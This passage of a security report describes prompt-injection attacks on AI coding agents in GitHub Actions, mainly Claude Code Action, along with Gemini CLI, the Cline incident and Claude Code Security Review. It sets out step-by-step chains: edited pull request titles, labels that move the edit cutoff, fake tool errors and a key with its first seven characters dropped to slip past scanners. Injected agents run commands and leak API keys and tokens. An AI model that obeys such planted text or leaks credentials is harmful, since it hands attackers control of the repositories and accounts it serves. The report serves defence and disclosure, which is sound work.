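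These are changes to the defaults, and many projects received them automatically because run-gemini-cli installs the latest Gemini CLI unless told otherwise. Developers often pin versions to avoid surprises from new releases, and projects that had done so with the `gemini_cli_version` setting stayed on the vulnerable release until somebody changed it.

The fix broke workflows that relied on automatic trust, because they could no longer load their project settings. According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI may also stop with an error when folder trust is on and the folder is untrusted. Under the stricter allowlist, workflows that had been using commands missing from their lists "may fail silently", according to the advisory. A triage run, for example, might finish without doing its job.

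Google's release notes don't reliably show when the protection arrived. They list workspace trust for unattended runs and a core tools allowlist under version 0.41.0, dated May 5, but the advisory lists the earlier versions 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3 as already fixed.

### What the trust guidance leaves to maintainers

In its trust guidance, Google asks maintainers to decide whether a workflow handles trusted data, such as code from the repository's owners, or untrusted data, such as a stranger's issue. If the data is trusted, they can set an environment variable that marks the folder as trusted. For untrusted data, they should restrict the workflow's permissions and tools before setting the same variable, but Gemini CLI can't detect whether those restrictions are in place.

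Google's revised examples all set the variable to `true`, even for triaging strangers' issues. This is reasonable if the folder holds only the project's own configuration, because opening an issue doesn't add files to the repository. But if a workflow downloads a fork's pull request, trusting the folder allows Gemini CLI to load the contributor's configuration again. That configuration can start a program before the agent begins work, and a short tool list doesn't stop that program. The guidance advises against running such reviews on forks but leaves the choice to the project.

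The advisory and the examples call the variable `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, while the guidance and the Trusted Folders page call it `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. The allowlist setting also varies. An early version of the guidance put the list under `coreTools`, but the revised examples use a `core` entry under `tools`. Google removed the older samples in a change that it said also corrected technical inaccuracies. Anyone who copied them should check that their version of Gemini CLI reads the setting, since an outdated setting name made the allowlist ineffective in the workflow that Pillar examined in June.

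Maintainers also have to choose what goes on the list. Google prefers built-in tools for listing, reading and searching files, and advises adding shell commands only when necessary. Lisichkin points out that an enforced list that includes `cat` still lets the agent read credentials from the runner's disk. Google also warns that a token with few permissions can be dangerous if one of them is `actions: write`, which allows it to start other workflows. Pillar used this permission at gemini-cli.

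Google was still changing folder trust in the autumn of 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix in version 0.64.0 for how the program passes on its trust decision in headless mode, but does not specify whether the error had caused any folder to be trusted more than it should have been.

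## Anthropic: pull request text changed after a maintainer starts Claude

Anthropic's Claude Code Action had an actor check, unlike Google's triage workflow, which had to respond to strangers. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) listed as its first protection that only users with write access could trigger the Action. That month, security researcher John Stawinski reported that an outsider could get instructions past this check by waiting until a maintainer had started Claude on a pull request, then changing the pull request's title before the Action fetched it.

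Programmers call this kind of flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks that something is acceptable, and somebody changes it before the program uses it.

### How the title changed after the check

Maintainers can start Claude by mentioning it in a comment. An attack on a run started this way has six steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with an ordinary title.
2. A maintainer looks it over and posts a comment asking Claude to review it.
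3. GitHub starts the workflow and gives it a record of the event. The record names the maintainer as the author of the comment and includes the title as it stood at that moment.
4. The outsider replaces the title with instructions for Claude.
5. The Action confirms that the maintainer has write access and lets the run continue.
6. The Action asks GitHub for the current details of the pull request, receives the new title and puts it in the prompt.

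Steps 4 and 5 can happen in either order, as long as the outsider finishes before step 6. A person has little time to change the title by hand, but the maintainer's comment is public, so a script can watch for it and make the change immediately. The Action can't fetch anything until the runner has started up.

The actor check passed correctly, because the maintainer had write access and had asked for Claude. But the maintainer had seen only the old title, and the Action treated permission to start the run as permission to read whatever the page contained afterward.

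An outsider could also have put the instructions in the title from the start, but a maintainer would probably have noticed them, since the title is the most prominent text on a pull request. Changing the title later avoids that scrutiny, although GitHub's public history of the pull request records the change.

Titles were also less protected than other text. The Action removed invisible characters and other hidden content from descriptions and comments before passing them to Claude, but it didn't clean titles this way until January 2026.

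The same kind of gap exists in systems without AI agents. Khan's *Who's SHA is it Anyway* describes one in Google Cloud Build, a service that builds software. Cloud Build waited for someone with write access to approve a pull request by commenting on it. The comment event contains the pull request's number but not its SHA, the identifier of an exact version of the code. A system that needs the SHA has to look it up afterwards, and by then the contributor may have pushed different code. The title flaw was easier to fix because the comment event contains the title, so the Action only had to use it.

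### From writing a file to running code

The Action's default settings did not let Claude run arbitrary shell commands, so an attacker could not get the runner's credentials just by injecting a title with instructions to print them. Claude could write files, however, because people use the Action to change code. Stawinski found that this was enough to run code on the runner.

Many programs on a runner read files to find out what to run. A shell may read a startup file, Git can run scripts called hooks when somebody makes a commit, and testing tools often have configuration files that name other programs. An agent that can write to one of these files can put a command in it for another program to run. The tool allowlist does not stop this, because it covers only the agent's own tool calls, and the agent's only call was a permitted file edit.

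Something must also run the malicious file after Claude has written it. In late 2025, Anthropic's published code for the Action included a step that ran after Claude finished, even if Claude's own step had failed. This step added a link to Claude's comment. Many projects add further steps, such as running their tests on the new code.

Confining the agent to the project's folder would help, but the folder usually also contains hooks and test configuration. It would be safer to protect those files or run later steps on a different machine without the credentials.

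### What the default example put at risk

Anthropic's 2025 example workflow responded to comments, reviews and several kinds of issue events. It passed the project's Anthropic API key to the Action. An attacker running code in the same job could look for that key and use it at the project's expense.

The job could also give the attacker access to the repository. In the standard setup, the Action acts as Anthropic's GitHub App, which an administrator installs on the repository. The workflow can request an OIDC token, which the Action exchanges for a short-lived token belonging to the app. An attacker's program in the job could do the same. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes another attack on the Action in which stolen OIDC tokens gave write access to repositories.

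The app could read and write code, pull requests and issues. In October 2025, Anthropic updated its security page to say that the app also requested four permissions for future features, including write access to workflows. An attacker might have been able to use these permissions if the stolen token included them.

By default, Claude commits its changes to a new branch and gives the maintainer a link for opening a pull request. The maintainer can then reject Claude's mistakes before they reach the main branch. This review does much less to stop an attacker who has the app's token and can use GitHub directly.

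Projects could also limit the internet domains that Claude could reach, using an experimental feature that was off by default. Anthropic removed it on November 24, 2025, while the title flaw was still open (Anthropic, 2026). The removal probably made little difference to security, because the feature relied on environment variables to direct programs to a proxy, and an attacker's program could ignore them. The documentation also suggested allowing GitHub's own domains, where an attacker could publish stolen credentials.

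### Whether every default installation was exposed

The claim that all default installations were exposed is fair in the sense that every default installation of the affected versions contained the flaw. A project did not have to turn on a risky option or write an unusual prompt to be vulnerable, and the standard example supplied credentials worth stealing.

An outsider could attack only if somebody with write access started Claude on a page whose title the outsider could edit. Outsiders had no such opportunity if a team used Claude only on its own pull requests, and they normally could not open a pull request at all in a private repository. The attacker also had to change the title in time, and the model had to follow the injected instructions.

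Requiring a maintainer to start Claude was still a weak defense on busy public projects. Reviewing contributions from strangers is a normal reason to install the Action, and an attacker could encourage a maintainer to use it by submitting a useful change. Reading the whole pull request carefully before mentioning Claude gave no protection, because the attacker could change the text afterward. If an attempt failed, the attacker could restore the title and wait for another mention.

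GitHub's fork rule offered no protection here, because it doesn't cover runs started by a comment, which is the usual way to call Claude.

### The fixes from July 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic received the first report of the problem on July 13, 2025, and fixed the title flaw almost six months later. In between, it added a warning to the documentation and made two code changes that covered other text.

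| Date | What happened | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| July 13, 2025 | Anthropic receives the first report | |
| August 10 | Stawinski sends his report | |
| By August 29 | Anthropic is developing a filter for comments and reviews edited after the trigger | Code |
| October 6 | Anthropic adds a prompt injection warning to the security page | Documentation |
| Between November 24 and about December 10 | Version 1.0.22 excludes descriptions edited after the trigger | Code |
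| December | Anthropic acknowledges that the fix is incomplete | |
| January 2, 2026 | Anthropic receives a new report, with a severity of 7.7 | |
| January 8 | Anthropic fixes the title flaw | Code |

The October warning did not mention edits made after the trigger, so it was of little use against this attack. It told maintainers to beware of hidden instructions in outside text and listed the kinds of hidden content the Action removed, while acknowledging that attackers might find new ways around the cleaning. It also recommended reviewing the raw text of outside contributions before letting Claude process them. But a maintainer who did this would have approved the harmless title, and the outsider could still have changed it afterwards.

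The two earlier code changes addressed such edits, but each covered only certain fields. Anthropic (2025) was working on the filter for comments and reviews by late August, less than three weeks after Stawinski's report. The December change added the descriptions of issues and pull requests. Neither change checked titles, which reached the prompt through the same request to GitHub.

The final fix came six days after the January report. Anthropic's *Releases* lists it under version 1.0.29, which uses the original title from the event instead of the fetched one. During review, someone pointed out that the Action still did not clean titles, so Anthropic added this step. The same release made the tool that commits Claude's files validate their paths, but the release notes do not connect this change to Stawinski's finding.

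All three code changes apply by default. Workflows that refer to the Action as `v1` received them automatically, but workflows pinned to an exact version did not. Pinning is common security advice because it prevents someone who takes over an Action from slipping new code into every project that uses it, but here it also delayed the fix.

### How the Action treats later edits

By January 2026, the Action's handling of later edits depended on the kind of text. It left out any comment or review posted or edited after the trigger. Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* explains that this filter guards against an attacker editing an existing comment after Claude has started.

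The Action also drops the entire description if someone edited it at or after the time of the trigger, because it has fetched only the latest version. It writes a warning to the workflow's log, but a maintainer who doesn't read the log may not realize that Claude worked without the description. An outsider can cause this deliberately by editing their own pull request, but this can at most make the review worse.

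For titles, the Action uses the copy in the event record. This is simpler because there are no times to compare, and stronger because a later edit cannot change a record that GitHub has already sent. Claude also still gets the original title if someone makes an honest correction to it.

The time-based rule works only if the Action knows when the trigger occurred. Some kinds of event did not provide that time, and for those the December code used the description without checking it. The developers explained in a comment that they did this for backward compatibility. Existing workflows that used these events kept running, but without the new protection.

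The rule only ensures that the maintainer had a chance to see the remaining text before starting Claude. A malicious instruction that was on the page before the maintainer commented still reaches Claude unless the Action removes it as hidden content.

### How a label could move the cutoff

In August 2026, researchers at CodeAnt, a company that sells code review and security testing, found that a collaborator could change the time this rule depends on. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes the flaw in version 1.0.185. The flaw affects workflows in which a maintainer starts Claude by adding a label to an issue. Anthropic's 2025 example already included labels among its triggers, along with comments and other events.

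The attacker needs GitHub's triage role, which projects give to people who help organize issues. Triage users can add and remove labels but cannot change code. If one tries to start Claude by adding the label, the actor check correctly rejects the run.

The weakness was in how the Action found the time of the trigger. It searched the issue's history and used the most recent time anyone had added that label, rather than the time of the event that started the run. It did not check whether the person who triggered the run had also added the most recent label.

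Jha illustrates the attack with a timeline. At 10:01, a maintainer adds the `claude` label to an issue and starts an authorized run. At 10:02, a triage user posts a comment, which the Action should ignore because it came after the trigger. At 10:03, the triage user removes the label and adds it again. When the maintainer's run looks up the trigger time, it finds 10:03 and accepts the comment because it was posted before then.

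The second label event starts its own run, which the actor check blocks, but the attack still works because the attacker only needs the event to appear in the issue's history. The maintainer's run then reads the comment with the maintainer's authorization and can edit files, commit them and push them to the repository.

In the first part of a two-part test, CodeAnt ran the Action's unmodified code with simulated responses from GitHub. The triage user's comment entered the prompt when the later event had the same label, but not when the label was different or when CodeAnt required the event to come from the original actor. Each case gave the same result in three runs.

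They then tested whether the comment could affect the repository. In the issue, the maintainer asked Claude to copy the latest release approval value into a file, commit it and push it. The attacker's comment supplied a value and contained no instruction to disobey anyone. The value appeared in a pushed commit when the cutoff was moved, but Claude created no file when the cutoff was left in place.

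This is convincing evidence that the cutoff failed, and it does not depend on the model following a hostile instruction. It is weaker evidence of how often the flaw would matter in practice. The researchers used a local repository and a local stand-in for the model service, and they wrote a task in which one value from a comment determined the result. A real attacker would also have to change the label before the maintainer's run looked up the history, which would be easier when jobs were waiting in a queue. Jha does not claim that every comment admitted this way would lead to code execution.

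CodeAnt reported the flaw on August 5, 2026. Anthropic confirmed it eight days later and rated it High, with a score of 7.5. As of August 24, CodeAnt had no confirmation of a fixed version. In the meantime, Jha advised projects to limit who could apply the label and to review a labeled run's output before another workflow used it.

As a lasting fix, Jha recommends identifying the exact event that passed the actor check and using it throughout the run. Requiring both events to have the same actor would stop the tested attack, but a maintainer might legitimately add the same label twice, and the Action could still pick the wrong event. Anthropic's title fix takes the better approach, using the title from the authorized event instead of looking it up again.

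### A pull request that supplied its own tools

Outsiders could also submit a pull request containing files that took effect when Claude started. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), published on June 10, describes a flaw in how the Action loaded `.mcp.json`, the file that lists a project's MCP servers. These servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard, the Model Context Protocol.

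The Action checked out the pull request's branch, read `.mcp.json` from it by default, and enabled every server listed there. An attacker could therefore list their own program in the file, and it would run on the runner, where it could take API keys and tokens. As with Google's folder trust flaw, the attacker did not have to get the model to do anything.

The attacker still needed someone with sufficient access to start Claude on the pull request, or a workflow that started it automatically. A maintainer could spot an unexpected `.mcp.json` in the list of changed files. But as Khan observed, a comment event does not identify a version of the code. An attacker might therefore have been able to push the file after the maintainer had looked, and using the original title would not prevent that.

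The advisory rates the flaw 5.3 (Medium), while Google's advisory rates its two flaws 10.0. The score is lower partly because it assumes that the attacker needs some privileges and that other conditions must be met. It also rates the direct damage to the Action as low, but the possible damage to other systems as high. A public project that routinely runs Claude on strangers' pull requests had more reason to worry than the score indicates.

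The advisory lists all versions before 1.0.74 as affected, including the 2025 releases, but gives the version that introduced the flaw as unknown. According to the release notes, in December 2025 Anthropic added loading of setting sources to a new way of running Claude, then made that the default in version 1.0.24. One of the three behaviors was therefore present by that version, but the notes don't establish whether the whole attack worked on every earlier release.

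Anthropic fixed the flaw by changing a default. Projects that used `v1`, `beta` or `main` already had the fix when the advisory came out, but those pinned to an older version had to update. By June 2026, Anthropic was also warning on its security page against checking out an untrusted branch into the workspace root, where Claude looks for project settings. Maintainers who write their own checkout steps have to apply that advice themselves.

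## Anthropic: workflows that anyone could start

Most of these attacks on Claude Code Action required a maintainer to call Claude first. Some projects removed that requirement with the `allowed_non_write_users` setting because they wanted Claude to sort issues that strangers opened. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any GitHub user start the agent.

In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed Anthropic how an outsider could use such a workflow to gain write access to a repository. RyotaK also found that outsiders could start some workflows that did not use the setting. While Anthropic was working on fixes, an attacker exploited a workflow with the same setting at Cline, an AI coding tool. Somebody later used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline.

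### What the setting switches off

Anthropic added `allowed_non_write_users` in version 1.0.6 of the Action, in September 2025. The setting takes either a list of usernames or an asterisk, which covers everyone with a GitHub account. The Action skips the write-access check for these users but does not reduce the agent's tools or credentials.

Issue triage needs the setting because most people who report bugs lack write access, which is also why Google's triage bot had no actor check. Listing specific users doesn't help much, because a project can't know who will report the next bug.

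The setting works only if the workflow supplies its own GitHub token, normally the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, instead of letting the Action obtain the stronger one from Anthropic's GitHub App. Maintainers can therefore limit the damage by declaring few permissions, provided the agent cannot access a stronger credential.

In December 2025, Daelman called the wildcard "extremely dangerous" because a privileged token almost always leaked in Aikido's tests. He does not say how many tests Aikido ran or which tools Claude had in them, so it is hard to estimate how often a token would leak in any particular project.

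### The warning and the example

By November 2025, Anthropic had already labeled the setting "RISKY" on its security page and advised using it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that labels issues using a token that can only write to issues.

The example triage workflow in the same repository closely matched that description. It ran whenever someone opened an issue, and its token could read code and write to issues. The wildcard was on, and a comment beside it explained that triage required the setting if people without write access opened issues, but did not mention the risk. Anyone who copied the file without reading the security page enabled the wildcard without seeing the warning. A maintainer who did read the page would have concluded that the example followed its advice.

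In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) argues that even the recommended use was unsafe. Permission to write to issues lets an attacker edit issues opened by other people, including maintainers. The workflow also needs an Anthropic API key, which is worth stealing no matter what the GitHub token can do. By default, the Action also posted a summary of Claude's work on the workflow run's page, which anyone can read on a public repository, so Claude could leak a secret there without using any tool that writes to GitHub.

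The example's prompt contained only a labeling command, the repository's name and the issue number, and Claude fetched the stranger's text itself.

### Accounts ending in `[bot]`

Projects had to choose the wildcard, but RyotaK's other finding affected projects that had left the setting off. It concerned GitHub Apps, which are programs that use GitHub through accounts with names ending in `[bot]`. In August 2025, Anthropic stated that apps and bots could not trigger the Action. The November version of the page said they could not do so by default, but could be allowed through a setting called `allowed_bots`.

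The code that tested for write access approved any run triggered by an account whose name ended in `[bot]`, without looking up the account's permissions.

An app can open an issue or a pull request on any public repository without being installed there, just as any person can. The developers may have assumed that an administrator had installed any app active on a repository, which is generally true of apps that change code. An attacker could register an app, install it on their own repository to obtain a token, and use that token to open an issue in someone else's project. The issue would contain the attacker's text but pass the check because of the app's name.

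Whether the run then went ahead depended on the Action's mode. In tag mode, Claude answers a request when someone mentions `@claude`. In agent mode, the workflow supplies the prompt, and Claude starts work as soon as the triggering event occurs. In tag mode, the Action also checked with GitHub whether the triggering account belonged to a human user, which stopped the attacker's app, but it did not make this check in agent mode.

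As a result, the weaker check protected the workflows that ran without a maintainer's request. A project could follow the security page, keep `allowed_non_write_users` off, and still have an agent-mode workflow that any stranger with an app could start by opening an issue.

### From an issue to write access

RyotaK described an attack on the triage workflow in Anthropic's repository for Claude Code. Claude had to fetch each issue with a tool, so the malicious issue's description imitated an error message from that tool, with commands to run before trying the fetch again. Claude treated the error as real and ran the commands.

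The workflow's tool allowlist had six entries, five for handling issues and one for listing labels. None was meant for reading files on the runner. However, Claude Code also runs certain shell commands without approval, such as `cat`, which prints a file. Claude could use `cat` to read the Linux file that exposes a process's environment variables, then publish the contents with the allowlisted tool for updating issues. The allowlist contained only the tools that the workflow added to those Claude Code already permitted, so a maintainer reading it would not have seen `cat`.

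The most valuable of the leaked variables were two that GitHub gives to jobs with permission to request an OIDC token. One holds the address for such requests and the other holds a credential to send with them. The Action uses them to log in to GitHub:

1. The Action sends the credential to the address, and GitHub returns an OIDC token.
2. The Action sends the OIDC token to Anthropic's server.
3. The server verifies the token and returns another one, which belongs to the Claude GitHub App and works on that repository.

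An attacker with the two values could perform the same exchange from another computer. Unlike Stawinski's attack through the pull request title, this did not require planting a program on the runner.

The app's token could write to code and workflow files. A workflow whose GITHUB_TOKEN could only read code could therefore still expose write access if it also had `id-token: write`, the permission to request OIDC tokens. RyotaK used the flaw to create a test commit, which is good evidence that it gave write access.

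Claude Code Action's own repository had a similar agent-mode workflow. An attacker who took over the repository could have put malicious code into the Action and reached the projects that use it. Projects pinned to an exact commit would have kept the old code, so RyotaK's claim that every repository using the Action would have been compromised is slightly too broad.

### Chaining two workflows

RyotaK reported the problems with the example workflow on January 17, 2026, five days after reporting the bot flaw. If a project ran the triage workflow alongside the standard workflow for answering mentions of Claude, an outsider could take over its repository without creating an app.

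The triage workflow's token could not change code. The mention workflow could obtain the app's stronger token, but only people with write access could start it. The attack used the first workflow to change what Claude read in the second:

1. The attacker opens an issue, and the wildcard allows the triage workflow to run.
2. Instructions in the issue make Claude include the GITHUB_TOKEN in its public run summary.
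3. The attacker waits for a maintainer to mention Claude in an issue or a comment.
4. Using the stolen token, the attacker edits the issue before Claude fetches it.
5. The mention workflow starts because the maintainer has write access. Claude reads the altered issue and leaks the two OIDC values.
6. The attacker exchanges them for the app's token and pushes code to the repository.

Both actor checks worked as configured. The maintainers had set the triage workflow to let outsiders start it, and the mention workflow correctly recognized a maintainer. The weakness was that a token with write access to issues could also change text attributed to a maintainer.

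Timing would have made the attack difficult. The stolen GITHUB_TOKEN expired when the triage job ended, so the maintainer's mention had to come while the job was running. An attacker who could run shell commands might prolong the job, as Pillar's researchers did in their attack on gemini-cli. On a busy repository, the attacker could also try repeatedly, since each new issue started another triage run.

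Both workflows came from Anthropic. Anthropic's setup process created the second by default, and its GITHUB_TOKEN had read-only access. RyotaK says many repositories inherited the vulnerable triage configuration from the example, but gives no count.

### The repairs in order

Anthropic made the repairs over several months, partly because RyotaK kept finding ways around them.

| Version or date in 2026 | Change | What a project had to do |
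|---|---|---|
| v1.0.30, January | Agent mode also rejects bots unless the project allows them | Nothing, if it used `v1` |
| v1.0.45, February | The Action uses the original text from the event instead of a later edit | Nothing, if it used `v1` |
| February 25 | Anthropic's triage workflows use a restricted wrapper for `gh` | Copy the script and call it |
| v1.0.65 | The Action no longer posts the public run summary by default | Nothing, if it used `v1` |
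| v1.0.77 | Claude Code removes many credentials from the programs it starts | Nothing, if it used `v1` and `allowed_non_write_users` |

Within four days of the report, Anthropic fixed the flaw that let bots start workflows. In the code change *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode*, ashwin-ant (2026), a developer of the Action, explained that users were getting banned because new commits on pull requests had triggered Claude too many times in quick succession. According to a note in the code, the check prevented loops started by bots. Neither reason concerned outsiders. Anthropic's release notes gave only the title of the change, so maintainers who had pinned an older version had no sign that the update was urgent.

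The new default also stopped some legitimate runs. Anthropic (2026) links the change to a fix in kernel-patches/vmtest, a project that uses Claude to review Linux kernel code. Its reviews had stopped because a bot started them and the maintainers had never listed that bot in `allowed_bots`. The developer who fixed the workflow wrote that they had "unknowingly relied on the bug".

A project can still reintroduce the flaw by setting `allowed_bots` to the wildcard. By June 2026, Anthropic was warning that the Action does not check the repository permissions of bots on that list, so on a public repository anyone's app might start the agent. Anthropic explains on the same page that `claude-code-base-action`, a simpler Action for running Claude Code, does not check the triggering user's permissions, so projects that use it have to restrict access themselves.

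The `gh` wrapper addressed a less obvious leak. The command `gh issue view` only reads issues, but it accepts a web address in place of an issue number. An injected instruction could put a secret into an address on the attacker's server, and the request would deliver it. The wrapper, which OctavianGuzu (2026) added in *Add gh.sh wrapper for gh CLI commands in issue triage workflows*, permits four commands for viewing, listing and searching issues and for listing labels, along with four optional flags. To view an issue, Claude has to give the wrapper a number.

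Checking arguments this way gives stronger protection than allowing a whole command, which was the weakness in Google's triage list. But the wrapper is a script in Anthropic's repository, so it did not protect projects whose existing workflows called `gh` directly. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) also added a precaution for Anthropic's own developers, an automatic comment requesting a security review whenever a pull request in the Action's repository adds or changes `allowed_non_write_users`.

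RyotaK considered the reported issues fixed as of version 1.0.94. Anthropic scored them 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses. RyotaK still recommends against using the setting, even in workflows without an obvious way to leak data, because Claude Code's permission system has proved fragile. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to get around it and run arbitrary commands.

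### Which credentials version 1.0.77 removes

The broadest of these fixes is in version 1.0.77. Whenever a workflow sets `allowed_non_write_users`, the Action now configures Claude Code to remove credentials such as the API key from the environment of the programs it starts.

According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code removes Anthropic login tokens, cloud provider credentials, login headers for a monitoring system, and the tokens that GitHub Actions uses for OIDC and internal services. These include the OIDC values in RyotaK's attacks. Claude Code itself keeps the API key, which it needs to call the model.

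The GITHUB_TOKEN stays, under both names workflows commonly use for it, because scripts such as the `gh` wrapper need it to reach GitHub. RyotaK's chain stole this token from the triage workflow. After version 1.0.77, an injected command could still read it, and the damage depended on the permissions the maintainers had declared.

For that reason, Anthropic tells projects to use the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and never a personal access token, which a user creates and which can stay valid for months. An attacker might recover a personal access token piece by piece over several runs. A GITHUB_TOKEN changes with every job, so pieces from different runs would belong to different tokens.

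Anthropic overstated the change in its release notes, claiming that it entirely removed an attacker's ability to read the protected credentials. On Linux, a subprocess may be able to read its parent's environment, as Pillar's researchers did in the test on google/draco. By June, Anthropic was calling the change "best-effort" and had added a second protection for Linux runners that have bubblewrap, a program for isolating other programs. This protection hides the Claude Code process from subprocesses, so they can't read its environment.

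Maintainers can turn the protection off if a subprocess needs one of the credentials. For a time, shell commands did not work at all in these workflows on GitHub's own runners, until Anthropic fixed the problem in August 2026.

### The file-reading tool

Neither protection covered a tool that didn't start a subprocess. Claude Code opens files with a built-in tool called Read, which runs inside the main process, and that process has the API key. In June 2026, Microsoft described how an injected instruction could make Claude Code use Read to open the process's environment file and obtain the key.

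Microsoft's researchers tested this in a lab workflow open to people without write access, so that the removal of credentials would be active. Their instruction presented the task as a compliance review and asked Claude to leave out the first seven characters of the API key, so the text no longer looked like a key. Claude did not refuse, and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not catch it. Those seven characters are the same in every Anthropic key, so an attacker could put them back.

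The test showed that the protection had a gap, but Microsoft gives no success rate for the injection. An attacker would also have needed a way to get the key out, such as permission to fetch web pages or post comments. The workflow file was public, so the attacker could check it for such a way before trying.

The researchers first gave an AI model access to a running test workflow and let it search for weaknesses for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They then gave the model the code for the Action and the Claude software that the Action runs, directed its analysis and tested variations until they found the flaw. Anthropic received the report on April 29, 2026, and fixed the flaw on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128.

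Since then, Read by default no longer opens some sensitive files in the directory where Linux exposes information about running processes. It still lacks the isolation that shell commands have, so a credential that another step saves elsewhere on the disk needs separate protection.

Microsoft recommends a design rule that doesn't depend on finding every such gap. An agent should never have all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A triage agent with the wildcard on has all three if it applies its own labels. A project could remove the third by having Claude return only label names and having a later step apply them, a division Google also used in its revised workflow.

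### An acknowledgement that Anthropic did not adopt

Anthropic considered making the wildcard harder to use. A commit of January 13, 2026, recorded under Claude's name, would have made the Action stop with an error unless the workflow also included a second setting, `bypass_write_permission_check_acknowledgment`. The security page in that commit describes this as a safeguard against accidental misconfiguration, and the commit lists the problem as low severity. The commit also added the setting to the example workflows, so people who copied them could have acknowledged the risk without reading about it.

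The change does not seem to have reached the Action's main branch. In March and June 2026, Anthropic's security page still had the "RISKY" warning but no acknowledgement requirement. Anthropic's *Usage* (2026), which lists every setting the Action accepts, did not include the acknowledgement in July. RyotaK does not mention it among the repairs either. However, the documents would look the same if Anthropic had merged the change and withdrawn it before March.

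Both modes now apply the same checks on who can start Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the run fails if a person without write access triggers it through an issue or pull request, or if any event comes from a bot the project has not allowed. The wildcard still turns off the write-access check without asking for confirmation.

### The attack on Cline

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered and triaged new issues. Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installations. The workflow had the wildcard on and put each issue's title directly into the prompt. It also let Claude run any shell command, edit files and browse the web, far more than Anthropic's example allowed.

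The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The maintainers had restricted the GITHUB_TOKEN, in line with the main advice in Anthropic's warning, and the only other secret directly exposed was the Anthropic API key. But an attacker who controlled the shell could also reach GitHub's cache, where workflows save files to speed up later runs. Workflows on a repository's default branch share this cache and can add to it even when the GITHUB_TOKEN is restricted.

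A workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025, GitHub has deleted old entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the real entries, then save malicious files under the same names. Cline's nightly release workflow restored its software libraries from the cache at about 2 a.m. UTC, and it had the credentials for publishing Cline.

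The publishing tokens were meant for test releases, but they could also publish production versions. The Visual Studio Code marketplaces tied each token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the JavaScript package registry, Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Cline later said that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a publishing token could upload a package without that approval.

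Khan tested the first stage in a copy of the repository, with his own API key. In every attempt, Claude followed the instructions in the issue title and installed a package that ran his code. He reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, then followed up on January 8, January 18 and February 7. He received only an automatic ticket number in reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow that day.

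By then, somebody else had used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructs the attack from public archives of GitHub activity. Khan's test copy was public, and its issues showed the text he was trying out. On January 28, an account named `glthub-actions`, with a lowercase L in place of the "i" in "github", opened an issue on Cline's real repository with a title closely based on one of those tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

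Cline's workflow used `v1` of the Action. If Anthropic had released the acknowledgement requirement in mid-January, the triage workflow would have stopped with an error before the attack, at least until a maintainer added the extra setting.

The evidence for what happened next is less direct. Khan saw unusual failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3. They matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had published for demonstrating cache attacks. He called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it. Bargury recovered the title of the malicious issue, which makes the connection much stronger, but the attacker had deleted the script that the issue caused Claude to download. The theft of the publishing token is therefore an inference, though a convincing one, from the timing and the known route.

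On February 10, someone anonymously emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. But it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) says the only change was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. The change did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

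The advisory rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Bargury rightly objects to that rating, since whoever held the token could have made the same installation step run malware. He thinks the attacker was probably a bug bounty hunter, partly because the same account had tested another company's GitHub workflows the day before. Cline now publishes through OIDC instead of relying on a stored npm token.

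## Anthropic: the Claude Code Security Review action

Anthropic's other Action, Claude Code Security Review, checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that a pull request's title could make the Action publish the API key it was using.

This became the first case in Comment and Control, Guan's April 2026 report, which also covers agents from Google and GitHub. The name is a pun on command and control, the system attackers use to send orders to hijacked machines and collect what they steal. Here the attacker uses GitHub for both, sending orders in a title or comment and reading the stolen credentials on a GitHub page.

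In the post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan calls this the first public demonstration of a single prompt injection pattern across three major agents. Four months earlier, Daelman had described the same pattern in products from all three vendors, but gave a full worked example only for Gemini CLI. Guan's claim is fair if a demonstration means showing stolen credentials from each agent.

### How a title became a command

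Anthropic launched the Action on August 6, 2025, according to DevOps.com's *Anthropic Adds Automated Security Reviews to Claude Code*. The Action copied the pull request's title into Claude's prompt without sanitizing it. Guan wrote a title that broke out of the part of the prompt describing the pull request and told Claude to run commands.

Claude ran `whoami`, which prints the name of the current account, and `ps`, which lists running programs and can also show their environment variables. The output included the Anthropic API key and the job's GITHUB_TOKEN.

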